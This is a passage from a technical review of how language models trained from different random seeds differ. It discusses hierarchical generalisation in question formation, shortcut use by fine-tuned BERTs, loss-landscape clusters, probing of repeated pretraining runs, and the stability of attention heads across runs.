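With 90% centre-embedded statements, the three-layer networks formed a single cluster around 70%, and few reached 100%. The six-layer networks fell into two groups, with most at 100% and some at 0%. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the smaller networks lacked the capacity to learn either rule systematically. Adding layers improved the typical run, but the worst runs got worse because they now applied the wrong rule consistently. An average would hide this difference, because 70% could mean that every run is right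 on 70% of the sentences or that 70% of the runs are right on all of them.

They also varied the share of copied statements that were centre-embedded. When it reached 10%, mean accuracy jumped from near 0% to about 80%. Runs scored either 0% or between 80% and 100%, and the mean rose because more of them fell in the higher group. Even when all the copied statements were centre-embedded, some runs followed the linear rule. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this training set may not have been varied enough, which would fit the results on the number of syntactic trees.

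As in the addition experiments, the scoring might have created the two groups artificially. If one run gave the correct auxiliary a probability of 0.51 and its competitor 0.49 on every test sentence, and another run did the reverse, the first would score 100% and the second 0%, even though the runs are almost identical. Their losses on the correct word would be nearly equal, at −log 0.51 = 0.67 and −log 0.49 = 0.71. Zhao and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with the loss and still found more than one cluster, which a statistical test confirmed, so the runs do differ in how much probability they give to each question.

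### Both rules inside one network

Transformers can take a long time to learn the hierarchical rule. Earlier researchers had reported that transformers failed this kind of test, scoring below 20%. In *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) traced the failure to the usual practice of ending training when accuracy on familiar sentences levels off. When they trained the models for longer on the same data, average accuracy across seeds rose to about 80%, and several runs became nearly perfect. They called this structural grokking, after "grokking", an existing term for when a network starts to generalise long after it has fitted its training data.

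They trained ten seeds at each of five depths, from two to ten layers, and counted how many runs eventually passed 80%. Most did at intermediate depths, but few or none did at the shallowest and deepest. The count may be too high, because a run that passed 80% and later fell back would still count as a success, and Qin and colleagues found that many runs swing this way.

Murty and colleagues measured tree-structuredness, which is how closely a tree-shaped computation that builds the representation of each phrase from its parts can approximate what the transformer does. Tree-structuredness rose during training at every depth and was highest at the depth where the most seeds learned the hierarchical rule. The size of the weights and how narrowly the attention heads focus also rose, but these measures did not distinguish that depth from the others. Because this comparison is between depths,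 it does not establish that tree-structuredness would distinguish a successful seed from a failed one within the same design.

The same method gives the tree that best matches the network's computation on a sentence. Over training, these trees moved closer to the correct syntax in all the networks, including those that never learned the hierarchical rule for questions. A network can thus group words roughly correctly and still produce "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" Agarwal and colleagues similarly found a weak relation between the trees a probe can recover and a model's grammatical behaviour.

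One possible explanation is that the network contains machinery for both rules at once. Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, tested this by removing attention heads from trained networks without changing the remaining weights. Their transformer had 48 heads. They gave each head *h* a gate g_h that was 1 if the head stayed and 0 if it was removed, and searched for the gates that minimised

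L_new(g) + λ Σ g_h

where L_new is the loss on 100 of the new sentences and λ is a small penalty for each head that stays. This search looks for a subnetwork that follows the hierarchical rule. To look for one that follows the linear rule, they instead minimised the loss on familiar questions while maximising it on the new ones.

They applied both searches to a network after 15,000 training steps, when it scored 30% on the new sentences. One subset of its heads scored 100% on these sentences, while another scored 0% on them and 100% on familiar ones, as the linear rule predicts. They could first find the linear subnetwork at about 6,000 steps and the hierarchical one at about 9,000, when the full network scored only 5%. Both remained for most of training, even as the full network's behaviour moved towards the hierarchical rule.

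A search over the 2⁴⁸ possible subsets of heads, guided by the correct answers, might be able to assemble either rule from almost any network. Ahuja and colleagues tried it on networks with random weights and failed, which weakens this objection. They ran a better control by changing the training data. When they added 10,000 examples that fit only the hierarchical rule to the original 100,000, the networks generalised perfectly after a few thousand steps, and 128 attempts with different search settings found no linear subnetwork. When they instead added examples that fit only the linear rule, the hierarchical subnetwork disappeared, so the method doesn't find whatever rule the researchers search for.

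These results suggest that runs that finish at 0% and at 100% could contain similar subnetworks and differ in which one has more influence on the output. Confirming this would require finding a hierarchical subnetwork in the 0% runs. The explanation may also depend on the network's design, because neither search succeeded on average in networks with only one head per layer, though the full networks scored about 70%.

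Ahuja and colleagues also offer a reason why transformers tend towards the hierarchical rule. They compared grammars by how well they fit the training sentences and how simple they are, and found that transformers usually generalised hierarchically when the hierarchical grammar scored better on the two combined. A rule that looks more complicated for questions alone can give a simpler account of all the words in all the sentences. Qin and colleagues object that this does not explain why models learn the hierarchical rule after the linear one, or why they learn it with only some seeds.

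### From unicorns to ordinary English

A language of about 75 words, generated from a handful of sentence patterns, lacks most of what makes English hard to learn. It also lacks some helpful evidence found in ordinary text, which contains some questions that only the hierarchical rule can explain. In the experiment by Ahuja and colleagues, adding such examples was enough to remove the linear rule. Qin and colleagues cite work by Mueller and others in which transformers first trained on Wikipedia or on speech to children generalised hierarchically. Full-sized language models may therefore rarely be evenly split between the two rules, at least for a construction as common as the question.

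The studies by McCoy, Frank and Linzen and by Qin and colleagues don't isolate initialisation either, because the seed set both the initial weights and the order of the examples. Some runs might follow the linear rule because of the sentences they were trained on at a critical moment, whatever their starting weights. Training networks with every combination of several weight seeds and several data-order seeds would show which source matters more.

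Experiments with BERT deal with the first problem, since they use natural text and a large vocabulary. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT 100 times on MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it, or does neither. All 100 runs started with the same BERT weights, but the order of the training examples and the random initial weights of the classifier on top varied. The classifier has 768 inputs and three possible labels, which gives it about 2,300 weights, compared with BERT's 110 million.

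On ordinary MNLI examples, the runs behaved almost identically. Their accuracies ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%, and any two runs chose the same label 93.1% of the time on average. Of the 9,815 examples, all 100 runs were right on 6,526 and all were wrong on 526.

The out-of-distribution test, called HANS, contains sentence pairs that expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence follows from another whenever it reuses the same words. It works often enough in MNLI, but it would imply that "The lawyer visited the doctor" follows from "The doctor visited the lawyer". McCoy and colleagues found the following accuracies, in per cent, on pairs for which this shortcut gives the wrong answer:

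| Construction | First sentence | Sentence that does not follow | Lowest run | Highest run | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | The doctor visited the lawyer. | The lawyer visited the doctor. | 0 | 66 | 19 |
| Prepositional phrase | The tourist by the manager saw the artists. | The artists saw the manager. | 4 | 76 | 41 |
| Relative clause | The actors saw the author who the judge advised. | The author saw the judge. | 9 | 67 | 33 |
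| Two nouns joined by "and" | The doctors saw the athlete and the judge. | The athlete saw the judge. | 12 | 72 | 45 |
| Passive | The student was stopped by the doctor. | The student stopped the doctor. | 0 | 4 | 1 |

Chance on this test is 50%. The worst runs applied the shortcut nearly every time, while the best did only modestly better than guessing. The contrast is clearer in the question task, where the successful runs are right on every sentence. Every run failed on the passive, so a single run would have been enough to discover that weakness, but not to estimate how well this kind of model handles a simple swap of subject and object.

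### Regions of the loss that match the shortcuts

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, examined the weights of the same 100 models. They measured the loss on ordinary MNLI examples along straight lines between the weights of pairs of models. The loss stayed low between two of the five best models on the word-overlap test, and between two of the five worst, but it rose between a good model and a bad one.

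To compare all the pairs, they used a stricter form of the loss barrier from the previous section. Their measure, the convexity gap, is the largest barrier on any stretch of the path:

CG(θ, θ′) = max over all pairs of points u, v on the line from θ to θ′ of barrier(u, v)

This distance detects a rise in loss partway along the path between two models, which comparing only the ends would miss. Juneja and colleagues grouped the models by this distance and found two clusters. A model's position relative to the clusters predicted its score on the word-overlap test, even though the distance was calculated only from the loss on ordinary examples and the test uses unusual ones. How sharply the loss rises around a single model predicted the score much less well.

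The larger cluster did better on the word-overlap test, so Juneja and colleagues call its members generalising models. But these models also used a shortcut based on sentence structure. They tended to assume that a sentence implies every complete clause inside it, so that "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would imply "The artist slept". The smaller cluster, which relied on shared words regardless of their order, tended to do better on these sentences. Neither cluster had learned when one sentence implies another.

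*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes the division by test score and the division by region of the loss as essentially equivalent, which somewhat overstates the match. Juneja and colleagues note that models near the boundary of the generalising cluster behave a little more like the other group, so the difference between the clusters is partly a matter of degree. The clusters also differ in their accuracy on ordinary examples, so the in-distribution scores are close but still slightly informative.

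More training does not necessarily bring the clusters together. Juneja and colleagues followed the models through fine-tuning on a related task, deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. Some word-overlap models near the boundary drifted towards the better group, while those at the centre of either cluster moved further into it. Most of the models therefore seem less likely to change rules late in training, as happened in the earlier question task, although fine-tuning is brief by comparison. It may be possible to predict early in training which shortcut these models will end up with.

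Differences in how the units are ordered could in principle explain the barriers, as they can between two equivalent networks. Juneja and colleagues searched for a reordering that would align the models, but the best they found with their method was the original order, which is plausible for copies of one pretrained BERT. The fine-tuned models appear to be in separate regions and to behave differently as a result. However, the experiment varied the classifier's initial weights and the data order together, so we can't learn from it which of the two determines the region a model ends up in.

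### Networks that have to find the grammar themselves

In grammar induction, a network receives only sentences and has to learn how their words group into phrases. Kemal and Lieck (2026), in *Hierarchical Token Merging with Recursive Autoencoders for Unsupervised Grammar Induction*, trained a network to compress a sentence into one short vector by repeatedly merging neighbouring units, and then to rebuild the sentence from that vector. They expected merging along phrase boundaries to give the best compression, so that the order of the merges would form a syntactic tree.

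Kemal and Lieck generated sentences of two to eight words from a grammar with 19 words and trained 96 networks on the same data, changing only the seed. The share of unfamiliar sentences that a network gave a grammatically valid tree ranged from 0.01 to 1.00, a result they call a seed lottery. They divided the runs into four groups of 24, with medians between 0.24 and 0.55. Always grouping words from the right gives a valid tree for 0.42 of the sentences, so many of the trained networks did worse than this fixed rule.

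This spread is nearly as wide as the one in question formation, but it doesn't show that equal scores hide different grammars. The networks were also poor at the task they trained on, with the typical run rebuilding fewer than one sentence in five exactly and the worst about one in fifty. Here too, the seed determined both the initial weights and the order of the examples. Kemal and Lieck suspect that the instability comes from compressing the whole sentence into one vector, because DIORA, an earlier system that predicts each word from its context, varied little between seeds on newspaper text. They had not tested this explanation.

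Kemal and Lieck's remedy uses the disagreement between runs. They counted how often each pair of networks gave a sentence exactly the same tree, then ranked each network by its average agreement with the others. They could do this without knowing the correct answers, and the ranking had a correlation of 0.86 with the networks' true quality. Networks that had found the grammar tended to agree, while the failed networks made different errors from one another. Kemal and Lieck kept the best-ranked third of each group, let them vote on the phrases in every sentence, and trained a new network on the resulting trees. Across seven groups, including three with freshly drawn data, the new networks gave valid trees for 84% to 99% of unfamiliar sentences.

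The same remedy, a vote among seeds, could fail badly on question formation, where the runs that go wrong can all learn the same wrong rule. Agreement between seeds is then no evidence that the rule is correct. When 99% of the copied statements were right-branching, the networks of Qin and colleagues consistently followed the linear rule, so a vote among them would have chosen "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

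Networks can also perform equally well and still build different syntactic trees. In *Understanding Syntactic Generalization in Structure-inducing Language Models*, Arps, Sajjad and Kallmeyer (2025) trained three kinds of language model that have a built-in component for constructing such trees. They trained each kind three times on about 100 million tokens of English, and again on artificial languages made of nested brackets, varying both the initial weights and the data order between runs. In English, all three kinds built noticeably different trees from one run to the next. In one kind, the trees overlapped 16% with a trivial tree that always groups words from the left in one run, and 40% in another.

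The bracket languages have known structures, so Arps and colleagues could check the trees against the correct ones. In one of these languages, some brackets can close more than one type of opening bracket, much as "fish" can be singular or plural. Of three runs of the same model on this language, two matched about half of the true links between brackets and the third matched 78%. Yet their accuracies at telling correct sequences from corrupted ones were within three percentage points of each other.

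## Where language models store linguistic information across repeated pretraining

In most grammar experiments so far, researchers trained small networks on artificial sentences or fine-tuned a pretrained model. Pretraining gives a language model billions of words of evidence about grammar, so separate runs may differ less. To test this, researchers need to train the same design from scratch many times on ordinary text, and they need a way to measure what linguistic information each trained model stores and in which layers.

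### Two collections of repeated runs

Sellam and colleagues released the finished weights of all 25 of their BERTs and, for five of them, 28 intermediate checkpoints each, which are copies of the weights saved during the 2 million training steps. In *Subspace Chronicles* (2023), Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues found that the earliest checkpoint, at 20,000 steps, was already close to the final model on many tests. They therefore restarted training from the same five sets of initial weights and saved 29 more checkpoints per run, nearly all from the first 20,000 steps. The restarted runs read the same text in the same order. They differ only in their starting weights and in dropout, which switches off random units during training.

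The PolyPythias models predict the next token, as most current language models do. The collection has ten runs at each of five sizes (14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million weights). Each run has 154 checkpoints and used the Pile, an English text collection of about 300 billion tokens. The main runs vary both the data and the initial weights, so Van der Wal and colleagues also released six extra models with 160 million weights, three that vary only the data and three that vary only the initial weights. Other researchers can use these to begin separating the two influences without pretraining anything themselves.

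All these models are small by current standards. Madaan and colleagues trained ten 7-billion-weight Llama 2 models from different seeds but did not release the checkpoints.

### How the probe works

Müller-Eberstein and colleagues designed a probe that reads from all layers at once, and van der Wal and colleagues later applied it to the Pythia models. For each token *x*, the probe forms a learned weighted sum of the layers, as in the study by Tenney, Das and Pavlick:

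h(x) = Σ α_l h_l(x)

It then multiplies this sum by a matrix θ to get a score for each possible label, such as noun or verb. Training adjusts θ and the layer weights α_l together.

Probes can score well even on untrained networks, as in the experiments of Jawahar and colleagues. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues found that probes of untrained BERTs had F1 scores above 60% on parts of speech and coreference. (F1 combines the share of correct labels that a probe finds with the share of its labels that are correct.) An untrained network still gives each word a fairly consistent vector, so a probe can memorise which words are usually nouns.

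They therefore trained the probe to minimise a description length, the number of bits needed to communicate all the correct labels to someone who has the model's internal vectors but not the labels:

L = −E[Σ log₂ p_θ(y | x)] + KL(β ‖ γ)

The first term is the amount of information needed to correct the probe's predictions, and it is small when the probe gives high probability to each correct label *y*. The second is the amount of information needed to describe the probe itself. It measures how far the distribution of the probe's trained weights, β, is from a fixed distribution, γ, that favours weights near zero.

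Suppose a probe assigns a probability of 0.9 to the correct label for each of 1,000 tokens. Correcting its predictions takes about 152 bits, and describing the probe takes another 200, for a total of 352. A probe on another model might make equally good predictions but take 500 bits to describe, for a total of 652. The first model represents the information in a form that is easier to use, even though the two probes have the same accuracy. The codelength ratio compares a model's total with the same model's total before training, so a lower ratio means that training has made the information easier to extract.

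The matrix θ also picks out a subspace, the set of directions in the model's vectors that the probe uses for a task. To compare two probes A and B, take perpendicular unit vectors that span each subspace, arrange them as the columns of matrices Q_A and Q_B, and compute

M = Q_Aᵀ Q_B, angle_i = arccos(σ_i)

where the σ_i are the singular values of *M*, which measure how far the two subspaces overlap. An angle of 0° means that the probes use the same direction, and 90° means that the directions are perpendicular.

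### The same amount of information in every run

Van der Wal and colleagues ran this probe on seven tasks: parts of speech, grammatical dependencies, coreference, named entities, semantic tags (word meanings sorted into 69 categories), sentiment and topic. At every model size, scores began to improve around step 1,000 and rose quickly until about step 10,000. On most tasks they then stayed stable, except in the smallest models. The final codelength ratios for syntax were similar at all sizes, while models above 100 million weights did 5 to 10 percentage points better on semantic tasks.

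They conclude that representations remain similar across seeds. The F1 scores and codelengths support the claim that different runs hold similar amounts of linguistic information, but they don't show where that information is. If one run stored part-of-speech information in layer 3 and another in layer 9, the first run's probe could put its weight on layer 3 and the second's on layer 9, and both could reach the same score.

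The subspace angles in this study also don't show whether different runs store linguistic information in the same subspaces, because each angle is measured between consecutive checkpoints of the same run. Late in training, these angles fell to around 20° in the different runs, so their subspaces were changing at similar rates, but possibly in different directions.

The study also reports that results correlate very highly between models of different sizes, at 0.99 for F1, 0.98 for the codelength ratio and 0.94 for the angles. Each correlation pools all tasks and checkpoints, and nearly every F1 curve starts low and rises over the same steps, which by itself would produce a high correlation. This is good evidence that the models learn at the same points in training, but two models could do that and still use different layers. The study does not report the probes' layer weights, so the best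 evidence about location comes from the BERT runs.

### The same depth, in different directions

Müller-Eberstein and colleagues applied the probe to the five BERT runs, adding question answering and natural language inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another) to the seven tasks above. They summarised the layer weights by their centre of gravity:

COG = Σ l α_l

The average layer number, weighted by how much the probe uses each layer, varied little between the five BERTs, which were pretrained with different random seeds. Some of that variation may come from the probes, since Niu and colleagues found that retraining a probe on the same BERT can change which layers it relies on. The true differences in average depth between the BERTs are therefore probably small.

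The change during training was much larger. Between steps 100 and 1,000, the centre of gravity for every task was in the lower half of the network. It then moved upwards until about step 10,000, and the tasks separated gradually until about step 500,000. Syntax and the simpler semantic tasks settled towards the middle, topic moved lower, and sentiment and natural language inference moved higher. The familiar layer hierarchy appears late in training, so comparing an early checkpoint of one model with a late checkpoint of another could show a large difference unrelated to their seeds.

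Probes can also have the same average depth while using different layers. A probe that puts all its weight on layer 6 has a centre of gravity of 6, and so does one that splits its weight equally between layers 2 and 10. This is a real possibility in BERT, because the probes used a wide range of layers for parts of speech, dependencies, semantic tags, named entities and coreference. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues published the full layer weights for each task and checkpoint, but not for each seed. Their results show that the average depth is stable, but individual layers may still contribute differently from run to run.

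The directions within the layers differed greatly between runs. At the same training step, the subspaces for the same task in two runs with different initial weights were consistently more than 80° apart. The angle was only about 60° between an original run and a restart with the same initial weights, even though their training texts differed slightly. The researchers conclude that the representations are more sensitive to the starting weights than to small changes in the data.

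That conclusion is correct for the directions, but it says little about how differently the runs process language. Rotating the residual stream can change every vector without changing a model's outputs. If the best probe for the original model reads the subspace Q_A, the best probe for a copy rotated by *R* reads RQ_A, and the comparison gives

M = Q_Aᵀ R Q_A

Most rotations produce large angles. Two random directions in BERT's 768 dimensions are typically about 88° apart, so angles above 80° are unsurprising between runs that began with unrelated weights. Two runs with the same initial weights start with the same set of directions, which may be why the angle between them is smaller.

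The runs also performed alike after fine-tuning. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues fine-tuned the BERTs on all nine tasks, and scores varied too little between seeds to show on their graphs. The same was true when they tested five of the tasks on new kinds of text, such as telephone conversations and tweets. These results don't necessarily contradict the wide differences among the 100 fine-tuned BERTs on sentences with misleading word overlap. Those sentences were built so that a shortcut would fail, whereas a shortcut that works on newspaper text may also work on tweets.

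### Different answers and two failed runs

Similar scores leave plenty of room for different answers. Van der Wal and colleagues found only moderate agreement between the Pythia runs on multiple-choice questions, with a final Cohen's κ of about 0.5. If *p* is the observed agreement and *c* the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

If the runs spread their choices evenly on questions with four options, chance agreement is about 25%, which means that two runs chose the same answer about 62% of the time. Agreement was higher earlier in training, about 0.7 near step 1,000, when the models were still doing badly. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the models all began by choosing the same wrong answers.

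Two of the 50 runs, both with 410 million weights, clearly went wrong. Van der Wal and colleagues identified them as outliers because their accuracy on four benchmarks was more than two standard deviations from the mean for runs of their size. They were also the only runs with sudden spikes in training loss.

To look for earlier signs of trouble, the researchers calculated statistics of the weights at each checkpoint, such as their average size and spread, and used a statistical model to sort the checkpoints into five states. The normal runs passed through the states in order. The two outliers entered the third state too early, long before their benchmark scores fell, and never moved on to the fourth. This is of limited use as a practical warning, because a run's final performance could be predicted reliably only after at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps.

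Both the training loss and ordinary benchmarks reveal these failures, so anyone who monitors training could discover them without a special grammar test. By contrast, in the question-formation experiments, where runs split between grammatical rules, those that learned the linear rule showed no problem on familiar sentences.

### When runs agree on the next word

Multiple-choice answers give only a rough picture of how two models differ, since a tiny change in probability can switch an answer and a large one can leave it the same. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the full probability distributions instead. They used five of the ten Pythia seeds at each size and a sample of 4,662 tokens. For two runs that assign probabilities p(w) and q(w) to each possible next token *w*, they calculated the Kullback–Leibler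 divergence:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(w) log [p(w) / q(w)]

The divergence is zero if the distributions are identical. Suppose that after "I like my coffee with cream and", run A gives "sugar" a probability of 0.8, run B gives it 0.6, and both give the remaining probability to "milk". With natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.09. If B gave "sugar" only 0.2, the divergence would be 0.83.

Fehlauer and colleagues found that agreement between seeds rises, falls and then partly recovers:

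| Training steps | What the models predict | Agreement between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | nearly the same probability for every token | almost unchanged |
| 16 to 256 | common tokens more often than rare ones, with little regard to context | rises sharply |
| 256 to 2,000 | tokens that depend increasingly on context | falls sharply |
| from 2,000 | tokens that depend on context, with growing accuracy | rises slowly in larger models, barely changes in the smallest |

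The models improved throughout training, even while they were becoming less alike. Models can match overall word frequencies in only one way, but there are apparently many ways to begin using context. The smallest models disagreed about as much at the end of training as at the start, but they still predicted better than untrained models, which agree closely only because they all spread their probability almost evenly over the vocabulary.

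At the end of training, runs agreed much better on function words, such as determiners, pronouns, prepositions and modal verbs, than on nouns, verbs and adjectives. For nouns, even the models with 410 million weights agreed no better than at the start, and sometimes worse. They agreed better on basic and finite verb forms, such as "go", "goes" and "went", than on participles.

Function words are also very common, and the runs agreed better on common tokens. Fehlauer and colleagues therefore fitted a regression with both frequency and part of speech, and it supported their main results. Predictability might be another explanation, since runs are unlikely to disagree much about an almost certain word. Runs did agree strongly on the most predictable tokens, but among the rest, agreement was about the same for moderately and highly surprising tokens. The runs seem to converge more on the grammatical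 frame of a sentence than on its content words. This is only indirect evidence about grammar, because choosing the right preposition doesn't require the hierarchical rule.

Agreement between the Pythia runs went through broadly the same phases on BLiMP's pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences as it did on raw text. The BERT runs of Sellam and colleagues also diverged and then slowly came back together, though their checkpoints start too late to show the earlier phases.

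In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen describe what the runs have in common by comparing models' predictions with simple statistics of text: how frequent a word is, how often it follows the previous one to four words, and how close its meaning is to the preceding text. Their models included all ten seeds at each of the five Pythia sizes, several runs of GPT-2, and six runs each of two non-transformer designs, Mamba and RWKV.

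All the models' predictions correlated most strongly first with word frequencies, then with the statistics of word pairs, and then with those of longer sequences. Together, word frequency, five-word sequences and similarity of meaning explained up to 98% of the variation in the models' log-probabilities, and more than half at every checkpoint. This helps explain why the Pythia runs are so alike at step 256. Later in training, these simple statistics explain less of the models' behaviour, and runs that go through the same phases can still handle the remaining context differently.

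### Grammar scores from one seed to the next

Studies that compare grammar scores must separate the effect they are studying from differences between seeds. Deng and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026), in *From Parallels to Divergence*, did this partly by running a large experiment. They created 96 artificial languages that express the same content, drawn from English text, with different word orders and grammatical endings. For each language, they trained GPT-2-small (about 124 million weights) from three seeds that changed the initial weights and the order of the data.

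The models had to prefer a correct sentence, such as "He likes readingca bookob", to one with an error, such as "He likes readsca bookob". They averaged 88.4% accuracy across 34 points of grammar. For languages with subject–verb–object order, models averaged 94.1% if the language marked the object of a verb and 89.3% if it marked the subject of a transitive verb instead.

Each of those two averages covers 16 languages and three seeds, or 48 runs. If σ is the standard deviation between runs, chance differences between runs give the gap between the averages a standard error of

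σ √(1/48 + 1/48) ≈ 0.2σ

The standard deviation between seeds (σ) would have to be about 12 points, which is very large, for a gap of 4.8 points to be only two standard errors. Seed noise therefore probably does not explain the gap, although the averages do not show how much the three runs of any one language differed.

*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues, 2026) studied pre-pretraining, in which a model trains briefly on artificial sequences before training on any ordinary text. In the main version, the model trained on interleaved brackets for 500 steps before normal pretraining. Models with and without this preparation differ only in their weights at the start of normal pretraining, so the experiment tests whether a deliberately chosen starting point has a lasting effect. Hu and colleagues had argued that training on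 brackets teaches a model about nested structure, which then helps it learn grammar.

Yamaguchi and colleagues tested models with up to 7 billion weights. In one setting with 3 billion weights, they repeated both kinds of training with three seeds, which changed the initial weights and the order of the data. The scores below are percentages averaged over checkpoints in the second half of training, and the effects are in percentage points.

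| Test | Without preparation, seeds 1 / 2 / 3 | Effect of preparation, seeds 1 / 2 / 3 |
|---|---|---|
| General benchmarks | 54.3 / 54.0 / 54.5 | +1.9 / +1.9 / +1.7 |
| BLiMP, all sentence pairs | 79.7 / 80.2 / 81.3 | −0.3 / +0.1 / +0.9 |
| Quantifiers | 77.8 / 72.4 / 79.3 | −8.7 / +3.9 / −0.3 |
| Words like "ever" that need a negative or similar context | 58.5 / 66.1 / 66.5 | +6.5 / −3.0 / +3.9 |
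| Subject–verb agreement | 86.2 / 87.2 / 85.5 | −0.1 / −1.5 / +2.8 |
| Agreement of reflexives such as "herself" | 93.1 / 90.9 / 94.1 | +2.9 / +7.9 / +4.7 |
| Ellipsis | 89.5 / 89.6 / 88.9 | −2.3 / −1.9 / −1.3 |

On the general benchmarks, the effect was positive and almost the same for every seed. On BLiMP as a whole, it was slightly negative for seed 1 and modestly positive for seed 3, so someone who had trained with only one of these seeds might have reported harm or benefit depending on the seed. The mean effect across the three seeds is about 0.2 points, with a standard error of about 0.4, so there is no good evidence that the preparation improved grammar overall.

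For eight of the twelve kinds of grammar in BLiMP, however, the preparation changed scores in the same direction in all three seeds. If the directions were random and independent, this would happen for about three. Reflexives always improved, for instance, and ellipsis always got worse. The preparation may therefore help with some constructions and harm others, with the overall score hiding both effects. This evidence is only suggestive, because scores on different kinds of grammar within one run are unlikely to be fully independent. The large swings came from quantifiers and words like "ever", where the unprepared runs also differed by about seven or eight points.

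Yamaguchi and colleagues prefer to explain the general improvement by a better ability to retrieve earlier parts of a text, but the repeated runs also raise a doubt about this explanation. They measured retrieval by having models repeat a list of nouns. The preparation lowered the average loss on this test by 0.073 for seed 1 and 0.040 for seed 3, but raised it by 0.014 for seed 2, where the general benchmarks improved just as much. The increase is smaller than the variation between checkpoints, so it does not refute their account, but it does show that the retrieval effect is less consistent across seeds than the general improvement.

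Part of the apparent difference between seeds may come from the choice of checkpoint. Yamaguchi and colleagues compared results at the last checkpoint of their main experiment with averages over the second half of training, for 12 combinations of model size and training text. The preparation's effect changed sign between the two measures in half of the combinations for BLiMP, but in none for the general benchmarks. In one 500-million-weight model, the preparation appeared to raise the grammar score by 2.9 points at the last checkpoint but lowered it by 0.3 points on average. A gap of two or three points between the final BLiMP scores of two seeds is therefore weak evidence of a lasting difference in grammar, unless it persists at neighbouring checkpoints.

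## Whether the same attention heads, circuits and neurons appear in every run

The repeated BERT runs held each kind of linguistic information at about the same average depth, but probes cannot show which attention heads or neurons put it there. Researchers usually explain how a language model works in terms of these parts. Many explanations describe a circuit, a small set of components that together carry out one function. Researchers normally find a circuit in a single downloaded model, and the finding is of much wider interest if other runs contain the same circuit.

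The universality hypothesis holds that separately trained networks learn the same features and circuits. It can be partly true. For example, two runs might solve a task by the same procedure but in different layers, or a single head in one run might do work that is divided among three heads in another. Head numbers are arbitrary, so researchers don't expect head 11 to do the same work in every run.

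### Matching heads between runs

Bali and colleagues trained 26 configurations of a transformer that predicts the next token. Twenty-four were small models, covering every combination of 2, 4 or 8 layers, 8 or 16 heads per layer, two training algorithms, and the presence or absence of MLPs (small networks that process each token separately). They trained each from 50 seeds, for a total of 1,200 runs. The other two were GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, trained from five seeds with each algorithm.

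They compared the heads on 100 short passages. For a passage of *n* tokens, a head's attention weights form an *n* × *n* matrix, in which row *i* shows how much token *i* draws on itself and on each earlier token. Write the whole matrix as one long list *a*. The similarity of two heads *h* and *g* is the cosine of the angle between their lists, averaged over the passages:

cos(h, g) = a_h · a_g / (‖a_h‖ ‖a_g‖)

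One run serves as the anchor. For each of its heads, the researchers found the most similar head in the same layer of every other run, then averaged these best matches over the *R* other runs:

S(h) = (1/R) Σ_r max_g cos(h, g)

A layer's stability is the average of S(h) over its heads. Suppose that a layer has three heads, A, B and C, in the anchor run, and that there are two other runs:

| Anchor head | Similarity to heads 1, 2, 3 of run 2 | Similarity to heads 1, 2, 3 of run 3 | Stability |
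|---|---|---|---|
| A | **0.96**, 0.41, 0.35 | 0.38, 0.44, **0.94** | 0.95 |
| B | 0.40, **0.90**, 0.52 | **0.80**, 0.47, 0.36 | 0.85 |
| C | 0.45, **0.62**, 0.58 | **0.58**, 0.55, 0.42 | 0.60 |

The layer's stability is 0.80. Head A has a close counterpart in both runs, though its number differs each time, while C has none. B and C share a best match in each run. Because the score allows two heads to share a match, a high value does not guarantee that the heads of two runs match one to one.

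In the 8-layer model with 8 heads per layer and MLPs, the stability of attention heads across runs fell from about 1.0 in layer 1 to about 0.70 in layer 5. In the 8- and 12-layer models, the least stable layer was 40% to 80% of the way through the network, and the gap between the most and least stable layers was wider than in shallower models. Probes usually detect syntax best around the middle of a network, so the layers where syntax is easiest to detect may also be those where individual heads are hardest to match between runs.

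Attention weights are never negative, so even heads with different jobs can have a fairly high cosine, and a stability of 0.70 does not mean that the heads are 70% the same. On a three-token passage, a head that always attends to the previous token and one that always attends to the first token differ only in the last row of their attention matrices, and their cosine is 0.67. On 20 tokens it is 0.10. Bali and colleagues found that middle-layer heads became less stable as passages grew longer, and some of that drop could come from the way the score depends on length.

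Middle-layer heads were also the least similar to the other heads in their own layer, which complicates the comparison between layers. If a layer's heads all attend in much the same way, each will have a close match in any run. The high stability of other layers may therefore partly reflect many interchangeable heads rather than particular heads that reappear. The score also measures only where a head attends, and two heads with identical attention weights can still copy different information into the residual stream.

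### Weight decay and the residual stream

The choice of training algorithm made a large difference. Half the configurations used Adam, a standard method for turning the slope of the loss into changes to the weights. The other half used AdamW, which also shrinks every weight slightly at each step:

w ← w − η(u + λw)

Here *u* is Adam's usual update, η is the learning rate, and λ sets the strength of the shrinking, known as weight decay. AdamW clearly raised the stability of heads in the 8- and 12-layer models and in all the models without MLPs, but the gains were small in shallow models with MLPs. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, hardly changed, so the models became more alike with almost no drop in performance.

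Bali and colleagues suspect that heads become unstable when their weights and outputs grow large. AdamW reduced the size of the heads' outputs. In all 18 configurations with at least four layers, stability was also lower in layers with larger query weights, which help determine where a head attends. But the correlations ranged from −0.03 to −0.96, each is based on only 4 to 12 layers, and both quantities may change with depth for other reasons. Comparing Adam with AdamW gives better evidence because only the training algorithm changes. The low scores found with Adam may therefore overstate how much heads vary in models trained with weight decay, a common practice.

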